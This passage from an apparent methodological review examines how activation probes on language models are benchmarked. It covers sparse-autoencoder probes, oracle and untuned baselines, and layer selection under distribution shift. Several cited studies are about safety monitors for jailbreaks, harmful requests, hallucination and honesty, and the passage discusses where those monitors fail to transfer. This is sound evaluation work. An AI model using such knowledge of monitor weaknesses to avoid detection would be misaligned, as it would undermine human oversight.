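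The choice of layer is harder to defend. The main experiments use layer 20 because the baselines did best there. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a concept may have a few clean latents at one layer and none at another. An ordinary probe can compensate for an unsuitable layer by combining many weak signals, but an SAE probe can combine only k latents. The reader proposed adding every method at a range of layers to the quiver. One of the researchers expected little difference, but agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes.

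The objection is plausible, since the best layer varied widely between properties in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments. Later work on Gemma-2-9B gives it some further support. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built very small classifiers by treating each SAE latent as on or off and joining a few of them with logic gates (for example, "A or B, but not C"). On 24 tasks, they compared these with a full SAE probe that could use 16,000 latents at layer 20 and the last token. The full probe had a mean accuracy of 81.66%, and small classifiers restricted to the same layer and token scored 7.64 points lower. Access to all layers and tokens closed most of that gap, and the final system reached 80.49% with an average of 3.8 latents.

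Using a fixed layer and token can greatly reduce the accuracy of a very sparse probe. But Spanioli and David added layers and tokens at the same time, and 61% of the latents they selected used information from the whole text, which suggests that the extra tokens accounted for much of the gain. A classifier with four latents also depends far more on finding the right ones than a probe with 128 does. The best ordinary activation probe was still more accurate than the SAE probes in their comparison.

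Adding layers to the quiver would make selection less reliable. Eleven methods at four layers give 44 candidate probes, and with 1,024 training examples, the validation set has only about 205 examples for choosing among them. Each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score to displace a better baseline, so the quiver can understate what one well-chosen SAE probe would add. Kantamneni and colleagues recognised this problem even with six SAE probes, so they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. The SAE probe still did worse on average in every condition. This comparison avoids the problem of extra probes but doesn't address the choice of layer, which was the same as in the quiver comparison.

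With very few training examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties by picking an SAE probe. This rule increases the number of datasets on which SAE probes are chosen, but its effect on the measured gain is less clear. If the SAE probe is actually a little worse than the tied baseline, picking it makes the measured gain negative instead of zero.

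The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, again at the layer where the baselines did best. They again found no overall advantage for SAE probes, but they tested only one SAE, with an L0 of 55. On Gemma, SAEs with a higher L0 had made better probes, so the Llama result may come from a relatively weak SAE.

### Studies with better results for SAE probes

Three other studies reported that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on at least some tasks: *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), the Anthropic work mentioned above; *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2025); and *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI. In all three, the successful SAE probes used every token, and none of the baselines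 used attention pooling.

| Study | Main tasks | SAE probe | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | bioweapons requests | maximum over tokens | raw activations, last token or maximum over tokens |
| Gallifant and colleagues | jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxic text | sum over tokens, then on or off | raw activations at the last token, word counts |
| Tillman and Mossing | harassment, violence, wrong answers, film reviews | maximum over tokens | raw activations, mostly at the last token |

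Bricken and colleagues trained SAE probes and ordinary probes on synthetic requests and chose the penalty strength for both on a synthetic validation set. With max-pooling, the SAE probes roughly matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary probes on the synthetic test sets. On requests written by people, ordinary probes did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest reported advantage for SAEs was on requests translated into other languages and encodings, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the ordinary probe 0.90.

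The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained on a mix of 90% biology text, so its probe benefited from a large amount of relevant unlabelled data that the ordinary probe never had. This is a legitimate advantage if a developer has such data, but the result doesn't show that SAEs in general transfer better. Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary and suggest that attention pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

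Gallifant and colleagues varied the layer, the SAE width and the pooling rule, and found that SAE probes often beat both baselines. But the results depend on whether one compares best or average scores. On toxic text in five languages, a probe on all the latents reached the highest F1 score (which combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct). Probes on a few latents, chosen by how much they differed between the classes, had a higher average score and varied less. Ordinary probes also varied less, but their best scores were lower.

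Comparing best scores favoured the SAE probes because their scores varied more. They also had more chances at a high score, because they were tried with several widths and pooling rules while the ordinary probes used only the last token.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested one part of this approach, converting each latent to on or off, and found that it made their max-pooled probes worse. This was not a full replication, because they took the maximum over tokens and used 128 latents, whereas Gallifant and colleagues had summed over tokens and used all the latents. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the pooling experiment shows that the baseline matters but cannot explain the whole disagreement. Explaining all of it would require matching the models, data, choice of latents and classifier across the two studies.

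Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with 512,000 latents for a version of GPT-4o. Max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on harassment, violence and wrong answers. They did worse on film reviews when there were few training examples, probably because the last token already contained most of the signal. Max-pooling the raw activations made the probes trained on them worse, as it had for Kantamneni and colleagues.

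The researchers tuned the layer, the penalty and the number of latents, but describe only training and test sets, with no validation set. If they tuned on test scores, both kinds of probe benefited, and the SAE probes may have benefited more because they had one extra setting, the number of latents. This extra setting probably matters little, since performance hardly changed with it. The lack of an attention-pooled baseline is a more serious weakness, because it leaves open how much of the gain comes from the SAE and how much from access to the other tokens. The advantage also didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of text. In two of four tests, SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary probes that had the same score on familiar data.

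In the software that Tillman and Mossing used, a larger value of the parameter C means a weaker penalty. The best value was 0.1 for SAE probes and 0.001 for ordinary ones, a hundredfold difference. Comparing the two methods at the same C, without tuning each one, can therefore be unfair, because it can easily leave one much closer to its best setting than the other.

### Results from 2026

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did use the same C for both SAE and ordinary linear probes. They fixed it at 1.0 because they were studying what a developer can do with only one to ten examples of misbehaviour, too few to spare any for validation. They compared 13 kinds of probe on spam detection and on a test of honesty. For spam, they followed Kantamneni and colleagues in using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a layer that had suited ordinary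 probes in that earlier study.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's main finding is that, with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples instead of balancing the classes raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. These figures are averages over the five of the 13 probes with the highest AUROC, so they describe the effect for probes that already did well on the test data. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report cross-validated results, but they took the examples for choosing C from a separate pool and did not count them, so a probe listed with three positive examples had benefited from more than three. The study is useful evidence about scarce data, but it wasn't designed to settle whether SAE probes are better.

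Newer SAEs have not clearly changed the result on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new design on the same datasets and on SAEBench, another set of tests. It beat the existing SAEs on SAEBench but made only marginal gains on the 113 datasets. Those gains are too small to support the paper's claim that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections.

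Perhaps current SAEs have failed to find the right concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests this with artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic-regression probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. The SAEs lost a good deal of information that was available in the activations. But the probes had labels for every feature, while the SAEs had to find the features without any.

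The result also depends on how many latents the comparison allows. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structures. An ordinary probe had an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, two common structures, while the best single latent had 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in one part of the model and 82% in another. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information but spread it over many latents. A new method that beats a single latent may still be no better than an ordinary probe.

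The clearest recent gain for SAEs comes from *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which detects unsafe text using only safe examples, a setting where ordinary supervised probes cannot be trained. Moving one anomaly detector from raw activations to SAE latents raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. A detector designed for raw activations might narrow this gap, just as attention pooling did for ordinary probes.

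## How published probing papers choose and tune their baselines

Machine-learning researchers had seen gains shrink against better baselines long before anyone compared SAE probes. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) documented a well-known case in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had reported years of steady progress from new loss functions, but some had given the new loss a stronger network than its baselines, and some had tuned on test data. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every loss the same network and the same cross-validated hyperparameter search, the newest losses did little better than much older ones.

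Several papers from 2026 describe their baselines in enough detail to work out which way each choice pushed the claimed gain.

### An oracle baseline with the wrong penalty

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, propose a way to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) without relying on a single layer. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, trains a logistic regression on each of the best five, and averages the five outputs. They tested it on three datasets of correct and false answers. The size of its lead depends on which single-layer probe it is set against:

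| Models | Single-layer baseline | Baseline AUROC | LayerMix AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | last layer | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.036 |
| Three base models | middle layer | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.013 |
| Three base models | best layer | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.002 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | best layer, weak penalty | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.025 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | best layer, strong penalty | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.003 |

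The three scores for the best layer are consistent. The 0.952 and 0.957 both come from a strong penalty (C = 0.001) and differ because detection is slightly easier in the instruction-tuned models. The 0.935 comes from a penalty a thousand times weaker (C = 1.0).

LayerMix always used the strong penalty. It seems to gain 0.025 over the weakly penalised baseline, but giving the baseline the same penalty removes 0.022 of that, or nearly nine tenths. Lee and colleagues ran this check themselves and conclude that LayerMix's benefit comes from combining layers and not from tuning, which is fair only for the remaining 0.003 of the gain.

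The same is true of the choice of layer in the base models. Of the 0.013 gain over the middle layer, 0.011 comes from finding a better layer and only 0.002 from averaging five layers.

### How the oracle layer was chosen

Lee and colleagues describe their oracle as the best layer picked after the fact, which would mean it was selected on test data. But another of their tables varies the number of layers that cross-validation selects, and its one-layer row is labeled "oracle" and has exactly the same scores as the oracle on all three datasets. Perhaps cross-validation found the best layer, or one just as good, every time. In that case the baseline doesn't require test labels, and matching it is no special achievement. Or perhaps the table reuses the oracle's scores, and the paper never reports results for a single layer chosen by cross-validation.

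The selection gap is probably a few thousandths at most, because the datasets have between 4,135 and 20,000 examples and neighbouring layers score almost the same. But LayerMix's lead is only 0.002, so even a gap of that size matters. If the baseline layer was chosen on test data, LayerMix's true lead over a layer that a developer could choose without test data is slightly larger than reported.

The choice of layer count, by contrast, favors LayerMix. It scored highest with its default of five layers (0.954), followed by seven (0.953), then three and ten (both 0.952). With three or ten layers, it would have had no lead. Lee and colleagues also found that a stricter nested cross-validation changed their scores by up to 0.010, which they call negligible. That is reasonable relative to a score of 0.954, but it is five times the lead of 0.002. The lead would survive if both methods' scores moved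 together, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

The better evidence for a small real gain comes from 22 instruction-tuned models that were not used to compare layer counts. LayerMix beat the best single layer by 0.002 on average on these models too. Across all 25 models and three datasets, it was ahead in 64 comparisons, tied in 8 and behind in 3. The 75 comparisons are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same three datasets, but luck in choosing five layers is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

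### Beating, matching or losing to an oracle

LayerMix beat the weakly penalised baseline by 0.025. That baseline was called an "oracle", but only its layer was optimal, and its penalty was arbitrary. Beating an oracle is strong evidence for a new method if the oracle was selected from configurations that included good values for every setting that matters, because it shows that no single configuration of the old method would have done as well on this test set, apart from the usual uncertainty of a finite sample. LayerMix's lead does not rule out that the baseline would have done as well with a different penalty.

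A new method that matches an oracle performs as well as the best single configuration without needing test labels. This is useful if choosing a configuration is hard. But the match doesn't show that the method extracts anything more than that configuration does, or that it makes the choice easier when ordinary validation already finds a near-optimal layer. Validation probably does find one for LayerMix, which starts by ranking layers by cross-validation.

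Losing to an oracle is weak evidence about which method to use. In the EEG experiments, the test-selected layer beat the validation-selected one by 0.034 on average, so a new probe could have lost to the oracle by 0.02 and still have been the better choice. As the two-by-two table showed, a comparison that is conservative when the claim is that a new method works can lead to a false claim that it doesn't. Papers that report a loss to an oracle therefore also need to report the validation-selected baseline before concluding that the new method failed.

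### When the favoured method is the simple one

Lee and colleagues also argue that complicated probes are unnecessary, because logistic regression matched or beat every other method they tried. The comparison supports this claim only if the complicated probes were carefully tuned, since weak versions of them would make logistic regression look better.

One of the baselines was SAPLMA, a small neural network from earlier work. At the best layer it scored 0.919, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression. Lee and colleagues also trained a different small network on the same layer, with 256 hidden units and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and it scored 0.952 as well. SAPLMA's 0.033 deficit therefore came from its design or training, not from being non-linear. The evidence that a linear probe is enough on these data comes from the comparison with the second network.

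The paper makes a similar claim about twelve more elaborate designs, none of which beat logistic regression. It lists one group of settings for each design, but it swept over penalties for logistic regression. Some of the designs also discard most of the activation vector, so they might have lost even with tuning, but we can't tell from this comparison how well they could have done.

CLAP, a published probe that learns how much attention to give each layer, scored 0.928 against LayerMix's 0.954. CLAP was trained with three-fold cross-validation and LayerMix with five-fold, so each round used 67% of the data to train CLAP and 80% to train LayerMix. This difference probably explains only a little of the gap. Several other published methods scored below 0.61, but they were designed to monitor a model as it generates its own text, and here they were tested on ready-made answers. Lee and colleagues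 acknowledge this and don't dispute the original results.

### Choosing a layer for only one side

A probe can gain an advantage simply because the baselines have no layer to choose. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared probes with two detectors that sample several answers to the same question. Self-consistency checks how well five sampled answers agree. INSIDE samples ten and measures how widely their activations spread. Across three models and four datasets, the best linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while no sampling method exceeded 0.541.

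Each probe's layer (block) is chosen from 29 or 33 candidates for having the highest AUROC, and the table reports that same AUROC as the probe's score. Self-consistency uses no layer. INSIDE does, and its layer could also have been tuned, but Aiersilan fixed it at the final block. Choosing the probe's layer this way and fixing INSIDE's both push the probe's gain upwards.

However, they can't explain most of the gap between the probes and the sampling methods, which was at least 0.367. Each test set has 80 examples, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.034. If all 33 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the best would add about 0.07 to the AUROC.

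The gap arises mainly because the methods receive different inputs. The probe reads the activations for the benchmark answer it is scoring, while the sampling methods receive only the question and generate new answers. Since the benchmark pairs the same question with a true answer and a false one, a score based on the question alone will be about the same for both. Its expected AUROC is therefore 0.5, however good the method is at its intended job. Aiersilan recognises this mismatch and does not present the result as a general failure of sampling.

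The claimed gain can depend heavily on whether a paper includes a baseline that uses the supplied answer. In the LayerMix study, INSIDE scored 0.594 on dialogues from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, while asking the model whether the supplied answer was true scored 0.812 with no training. LayerMix's lead on that dataset is 0.368 over INSIDE and 0.150 over the question, so leaving out the question could more than double the claimed gain. The question scored much lower on the other two datasets (0.621 and 0.548), so it isn't a uniformly strong baseline.

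Although another table in Aiersilan favours the new probes, the one that reports accuracy instead of AUROC gives the sampling baselines an advantage. The probes use a fixed threshold of 0.5, while the other methods use whichever threshold best separates the labelled examples. This explains how INSIDE could have an accuracy of 0.528 on a dataset where its AUROC was 0.433, which is worse than guessing.

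### A strong baseline that needs no activations

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show in *Confidence Without Cause* how much a probe's gain can vary when only the baseline changes. They wrote physics problems in groups of four that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one group, a question about a moving object's kinetic energy also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which ranges from 10 to 80 square metres. A group counts as sensitive if changing the detail cuts the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. They use the probe to predict whether a group is sensitive from the model's activations on the prompts, before the model writes anything.

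On 135 groups, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760. Its lead over the other predictors was:

| Predictor | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to judge | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 | 0.161 |
| Word statistics of the prompt | 0.651 | 0.108 |
| Comparing the answers to two versions | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Nine simple measurements combined | 0.705 | 0.055 |
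| Entropy of the next token, fitted to the labels | 0.727 | 0.033 |
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 | −0.006 |

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. Computing it requires only the model's output probabilities, which come from the same forward pass as the activations. The gain over the entropy baseline is 0.033, but a paper that used only word statistics as a baseline, as many probing papers do, could have reported a gain of 0.11.

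Mishra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether the 0.033 lead could be due to chance. They drew 135 groups at random with replacement, scored both predictors on the same draw, and recorded the difference, repeating this 10,000 times. The 95% interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141. If its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, roughly 1,400 groups would be needed for the interval around a lead of 0.033 to exclude zero. The data are therefore consistent with reading the activations giving no benefit or a sizeable one.

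Even the 0.033 lead is probably slightly too high. The probe's layer was the best of 28 on the same data, while entropy had no layer to choose. The interval doesn't account for this selection, as Mishra and colleagues say in their limitations. The probe also averages activations over all four versions of a problem, whereas a deployed monitor would normally see only one. A probe on single versions scored 0.747, which reduces the lead to 0.020.

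The choice of metric can also change which method looks better. The probe had a better AUROC and Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities), which the abstract mentions. Entropy did better on the other three measures: average precision, calibration error, and the share of sensitive problems missed when 10% of stable ones are wrongly flagged (64% for entropy, 71% for the probe). None of these differences is likely to be reliable with 135 groups, but picking the metric after seeing the scores would be another way to select on test data.

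Mishra and colleagues rightly conclude from their results that researchers should compare a probe with a fitted baseline that takes little compute, using the same resampled data. The last row of the table suggests another baseline, a probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It predicted sensitivity as well as the sensitivity probe did. Removing the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness explains left an AUROC of 0.738, so the two probes don't carry identical information. But someone who already runs a correctness probe may gain little from adding a sensitivity probe.

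### Baselines that depend on the optimiser

Tuning a baseline includes choosing how to train it. The research group EleutherAI compared attention-pooled probes with simpler probes on the last token or the mean over tokens. It trained the mean probes with two optimisers, AdamW and LBFGS, and those trained with LBFGS generally did better. AdamW adjusts the weights in many small steps, while LBFGS also estimates how the slope of the loss is changing, which suits small problems like these.

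The baseline's optimiser changes the result for attention probes. In one collection of datasets, attention probes with eight heads (eight separate weightings of the tokens) beat mean probes trained with AdamW on every dataset, but beat those trained with LBFGS on only most of them. A logistic regression has a single best solution, so two optimisers that both reached it would produce the same probe. A difference between the probes suggests that at least one optimiser stopped short. Training the baseline with the less effective optimiser inflates the new method's gain, and few readers would notice, because papers rarely give the optimiser more than a line in an appendix.

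The better simple baseline was generally the mean probe on the first collection and the last-token probe on the second, Neurons in a Haystack. On the second, even a single-head attention probe beat the mean probe, but an eight-head probe did not clearly beat the last-token probe. A paper could therefore honestly report an improvement or no clear improvement there, depending on which of these two standard baselines it included.

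An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the final token, so with perfect training it should never fit the training data worse. The extra flexibility can still hurt on test data. EleutherAI trained the attention probes only with AdamW, so some of the probes' noisy results may come from how they were trained. If so, the comparison understates how well attention probes can perform. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple probe suits the dataset.

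### Does an untuned baseline favour the baseline?

Researchers sometimes leave the baseline at its published settings and describe this as cautious. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) go further in an appendix to *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, claiming that tuning their own method but not the baseline makes the comparison "biased against the proposed rule". Their study is about image classification, not probing, but the claim applies to any comparison of two tunable methods.

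Sukumar and Thayasiyam worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels. The standard procedure makes 64 random crops of an image, keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident, and averages the predictions for those crops. The new rule they tested ranks crops by a mixture of confidence and size, since a larger crop is more likely to contain the object. It has two settings, the weight on size and the number of crops to keep. They chose both by cross-fitting, which meant dividing the images into five parts and scoring each part with the settings that worked best on the other four.

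Cross-fitting removes the optimistic bias from the new rule's score. It doesn't create a bias in the opposite direction. Meanwhile, the old rule may have scored lower than it could have. The gain then has two parts:

gain = (new rule tuned − old rule tuned) + (old rule tuned − old rule at published settings).

The claimed gain combines the contribution of crop size with the benefit of tuning the old rule, which the comparison credits to the new rule. If tuning helps the old rule on average, the claimed gain is too large. The appendix therefore gets the direction of the error wrong, at least in the usual case.

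Tuning can lower the score, as it did in this study on DTD, a dataset of textures. Crop size carried no useful signal there, and cross-fitting pushed its weight towards zero. The result was close to the old rule with a tuned number of crops, and it scored 0.8 points below the published setting. The comparison would be biased against the new rule only if tuning lowered scores on average over the 15 datasets, and the paper gives no evidence that it does.

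Sukumar and Thayasiyam are more careful in the main text than in the appendix. In the main text, they decline to claim that the asymmetry favours the baseline, and they admit that part of the gain could come from the freedom to choose how many crops to keep. They argue that this concern is limited because setting the weight on size to zero recovers the old rule, but it does so only if the number of crops also stays at its published value. The paper lacks a control that sets the weight to zero and cross-fits only the number of crops.

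The new rule improved average accuracy by 0.98 points over the standard confidence score, but by only about 0.6 points over a stronger baseline that measures confidence with a different formula. Combining crop size with this stronger score beat the better of the two alone in none of eight configurations. There is still good evidence that crop size carries some information, because how well it separated good crops from bad ones on half of the images closely predicted which datasets gained on the other half (a rank correlation of 0.88). This explains why some datasets gained more than others, but it doesn't show how much of the average gain would remain against a tuned baseline.

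### How often new methods beat the baselines in their own papers

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, looked for signs of favourable baselines across the field of feature selection. Feature selection picks a useful subset of input variables, much as an SAE probe picks latents. They chose 28 well-known papers by hand and recorded how often the new methods beat every baseline on a dataset. The average win rate was 78% across the 25 papers for which it could be calculated.

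If all the methods in each paper had been equally good, the new ones would have won about 31% of the time on average. Researchers are more likely to publish methods that really are better, so the 78% win rate doesn't by itself show bias. It is also somewhat too high, because when a paper reported several set-ups, Ebiele and colleagues recorded the one with the highest win rate, which is the same kind of selection they are investigating.

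They emphasise that win rates fall as papers include more baselines and more datasets. Together with the number of new methods, these counts explain 33% of the variation in win rates. Grouping their data by the number of baselines gives this:

| Baselines in the paper | Papers | Average win rate | Expected if all methods were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 8 | 82% | 46% |
| 3 to 5 | 9 | 87% | 33% |
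| 7 or more | 8 | 65% | 12% |

A new method wins only if it beats every baseline, so more baselines would lower the win rate even if nobody had chosen them to flatter the new method. Compared with chance, the papers with many baselines report the most impressive results. The association between fewer baselines and more wins is therefore weak evidence of biased choices.

More worryingly, only 6 of the 28 papers reported the result of using all the features, which is the obvious way to check whether selecting features improves accuracy at all. A probing paper would make the equivalent omission if it compared several elaborate probes with one another but left out a well-tuned logistic regression.

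### Comparing the methods at every layer

A paper can keep the choice of layer from deciding a comparison by showing results for every layer. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for methods that use a network's weights, instead of its activations, to work out which classes of images it was trained on. Earlier methods, including multi-view probing, multiply a layer's weights by a few learned vectors and classify the result. The new method first subtracts a reference, which starts as the average weights of related networks and then adapts during training.

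Shin and colleagues plot the test accuracy of three methods at every layer, averaged over five seeds, and mark the layer that validation data selected for each method. The headline scores come from these marked layers, so they show the accuracy a developer would get. The full plot shows that the new method's lead mostly doesn't depend on a particular layer, since the methods tend to do well at the same layers and the new one is generally ahead where accuracy is high.

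Highlighting only the layer with the largest gain would remove this advantage. In the earlier calculation with 32 layers, two identical methods differed by nearly three points at the layer where the gap was widest. Averaging the gap over all layers involves no selection, but it gives equal weight to layers that nobody would use. Plotting the full curve and marking the layers selected on validation data avoids both problems.

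A baseline can still be weak in other ways when every layer is shown, so Shin and colleagues added further controls. Adding a more complex type of response to multi-view probing raised its accuracy on one family of networks from 91.1% to 93.7%. One control, a classifier of the same size without that response, reached 92.4%, so about half of the improvement came from the larger classifier. On a second family, the control produced nearly all of the improvement.

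Another control used the average of the related networks' weights as the reference, with no further learning. On average over four families of networks, the full method beat multi-view probing by 3.9 points, but its lead fell to 1.2 points when the average weights were subtracted before multi-view probing. Shin and colleagues regard this subtraction as a version of their own idea, and the result supports their view that the reference matters. But subtracting the average is also a standard preprocessing step, and a developer who already used it with multi-view probing could expect only about a third of the headline gain.

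## Selection when the test data differ from the validation data

Results from a layer chosen on validation data show what a developer would get only if those data resemble the data the probe will be used on. For safety probes, they often don't. Real examples of deception or serious misuse are rare, so researchers generate synthetic ones. McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and tool-use records. Cost can also keep the training data narrow. Kramár and colleagues needed probes that work on prompts of up to a million tokens, but training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. And attackers can change their methods after the developer has finished the probe.

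If the training data differ from the test data, a validation set split off from the training data may rank the configurations in the wrong order. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose one SAE probe in advance for their tests with flipped labels and altered texts.

### A gap that more test data cannot close

Suppose a baseline probe has two candidate layers with these true AUROCs:

| | Synthetic validation data | Real test data |
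|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Layer 20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

With a large validation set, the experimenter picks layer 12 and scores about 0.80 on the test data, where layer 20 would have scored 0.86. The next table compares the expected selection gap in this case with the gap for two layers that are equally good on the test data. The noise is independent for each layer.

| Test examples | Noise per layer | Gap, equally good layers | Gap, this example |
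|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.060 |

More test data removes the part of the gap due to chance, but not the part due to a truly worse choice. More validation data can increase that second part. With a small validation set (noise of 0.02 per layer), the experimenter picks layer 12 76% of the time, and the average test score is 0.814. With unlimited validation data, the experimenter always picks layer 12, and the score falls to 0.800.

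A new probe that scores 0.85 on the real data would beat this validation-selected baseline by five points and lose to the oracle baseline by one. The oracle baseline's advantage comes from the signal in layer 20 rather than from luck, but a developer with only synthetic data would have no way to identify that layer.

### Three selection rules from image classification

Researchers in domain generalisation have studied this problem for longer. They train a classifier on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and test it on one it has never seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers in the field used different selection rules or did not describe them at all. They compared three:

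1. **Training-domain validation.** Keep back part of every training domain, pool these parts, and choose the configuration with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. **Leave one domain out.** Train each configuration several times, leaving out a different training domain each time. Choose the configuration with the best average accuracy on the domains left out, then retrain it on all of them.
3. **Oracle with limited access.** Choose on labelled data from the test domain, with only 20 configurations per algorithm and no choice of when to stop training.

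Unlike a test-selected baseline, this oracle made its choice on one fifth of the test domain and was scored on the other four fifths. Its score therefore owes little to lucky selection, and its advantage over the first rule comes mostly from choosing better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still rejected it as a benchmarking method because it needs data from the test domain. They recommended that every algorithm come with its own selection rule, and that researchers label oracle results as such and never compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

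"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine algorithms on seven datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. The table shows the accuracy of plain training and of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to make a network ignore cues whose meaning changes between domains.

| Selection rule | Plain, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Plain, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
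| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour helps predict its label, but the strength and direction of the link vary by domain. Validation on the training domains favours models that use colour, which IRM should avoid. IRM's gain over plain training is −0.2 points with this validation and +11.7 points when both algorithms use the oracle. If only IRM used the oracle, the gain would be +18.2 points.

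On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, IRM trails plain training by an average of about 1.1 points with training-domain validation and 1.8 with the oracle, so its small overall lead under the oracle comes entirely from Colored MNIST. That dataset also accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that plain training loses with leave-one-domain-out validation.

### Attempts at a better rule

Leaving a domain out gave poor results, although it seems closer to the real task than pooled validation. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a more careful version. It takes the 16 of 64 configurations with the best pooled validation scores, then picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across the left-out domains. This favours configurations that do consistently well across domains.

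Zaveri designed the rule using target results from two image benchmarks, then tested it unchanged on two others with 14 target domains in total. It gained 0.097 percentage points over pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. In all 14 domains, the configuration it chose scored better than the pooled choice on the rule's own criterion, but it performed better on the target in only five and worse in the other nine. The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good, but there is no sign of a dependable improvement.

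On the two development benchmarks, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations, which makes it possible to compare how well a score ranks the whole pool with how well it picks a winner:

| Selection score | Rank correlation with target accuracy | Points lost against the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.874 | 0.94 |
| Left-out domains, mean | 0.824 | 2.06 |
| Left-out domains, mean minus standard deviation | 0.747 | 1.16 |

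The last score ranks the configurations least accurately, but selecting with it loses less test performance than selecting with the score above it. This can happen because correlation rises when a score puts plainly bad configurations at the bottom, while selection depends only on the order at the top. A high correlation between validation and test scores across layers therefore doesn't show that validation picks a good layer.

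The loss from choosing without target data varies a lot. In the 2020 experiments, plain training lost 1.9 points. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes. Validation on familiar combinations was usually the best available rule, but accuracy still differed from the oracle's by 9.26% on average. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes such losses largely to misleading correlations that the validation set shares with the training data.

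Another option is to validate on data from neither the training nor the test distribution, which *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) lists as a separate rule. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) likewise distinguishes selection on labelled stand-ins for the target from selection on training-domain data alone. However, *PEER pressure* (2025) still tuned directly on the test domain, citing earlier work as precedent.

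### Probes chosen on other data

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes probes by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic training data. Layer 30 scored slightly higher in a later run, but they kept layer 31. They used no target labels to make this choice, but they also couldn't tell from the cross-validation scores whether another layer would have transferred better.

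They compared pooling rules on development data from four of their six target datasets, and used the same data to choose among four prompts for each language-model baseline. Both the pooling rule and the prompts were therefore chosen with some access to the target datasets. The other two datasets had no development data, so they are a cleaner test of transfer.

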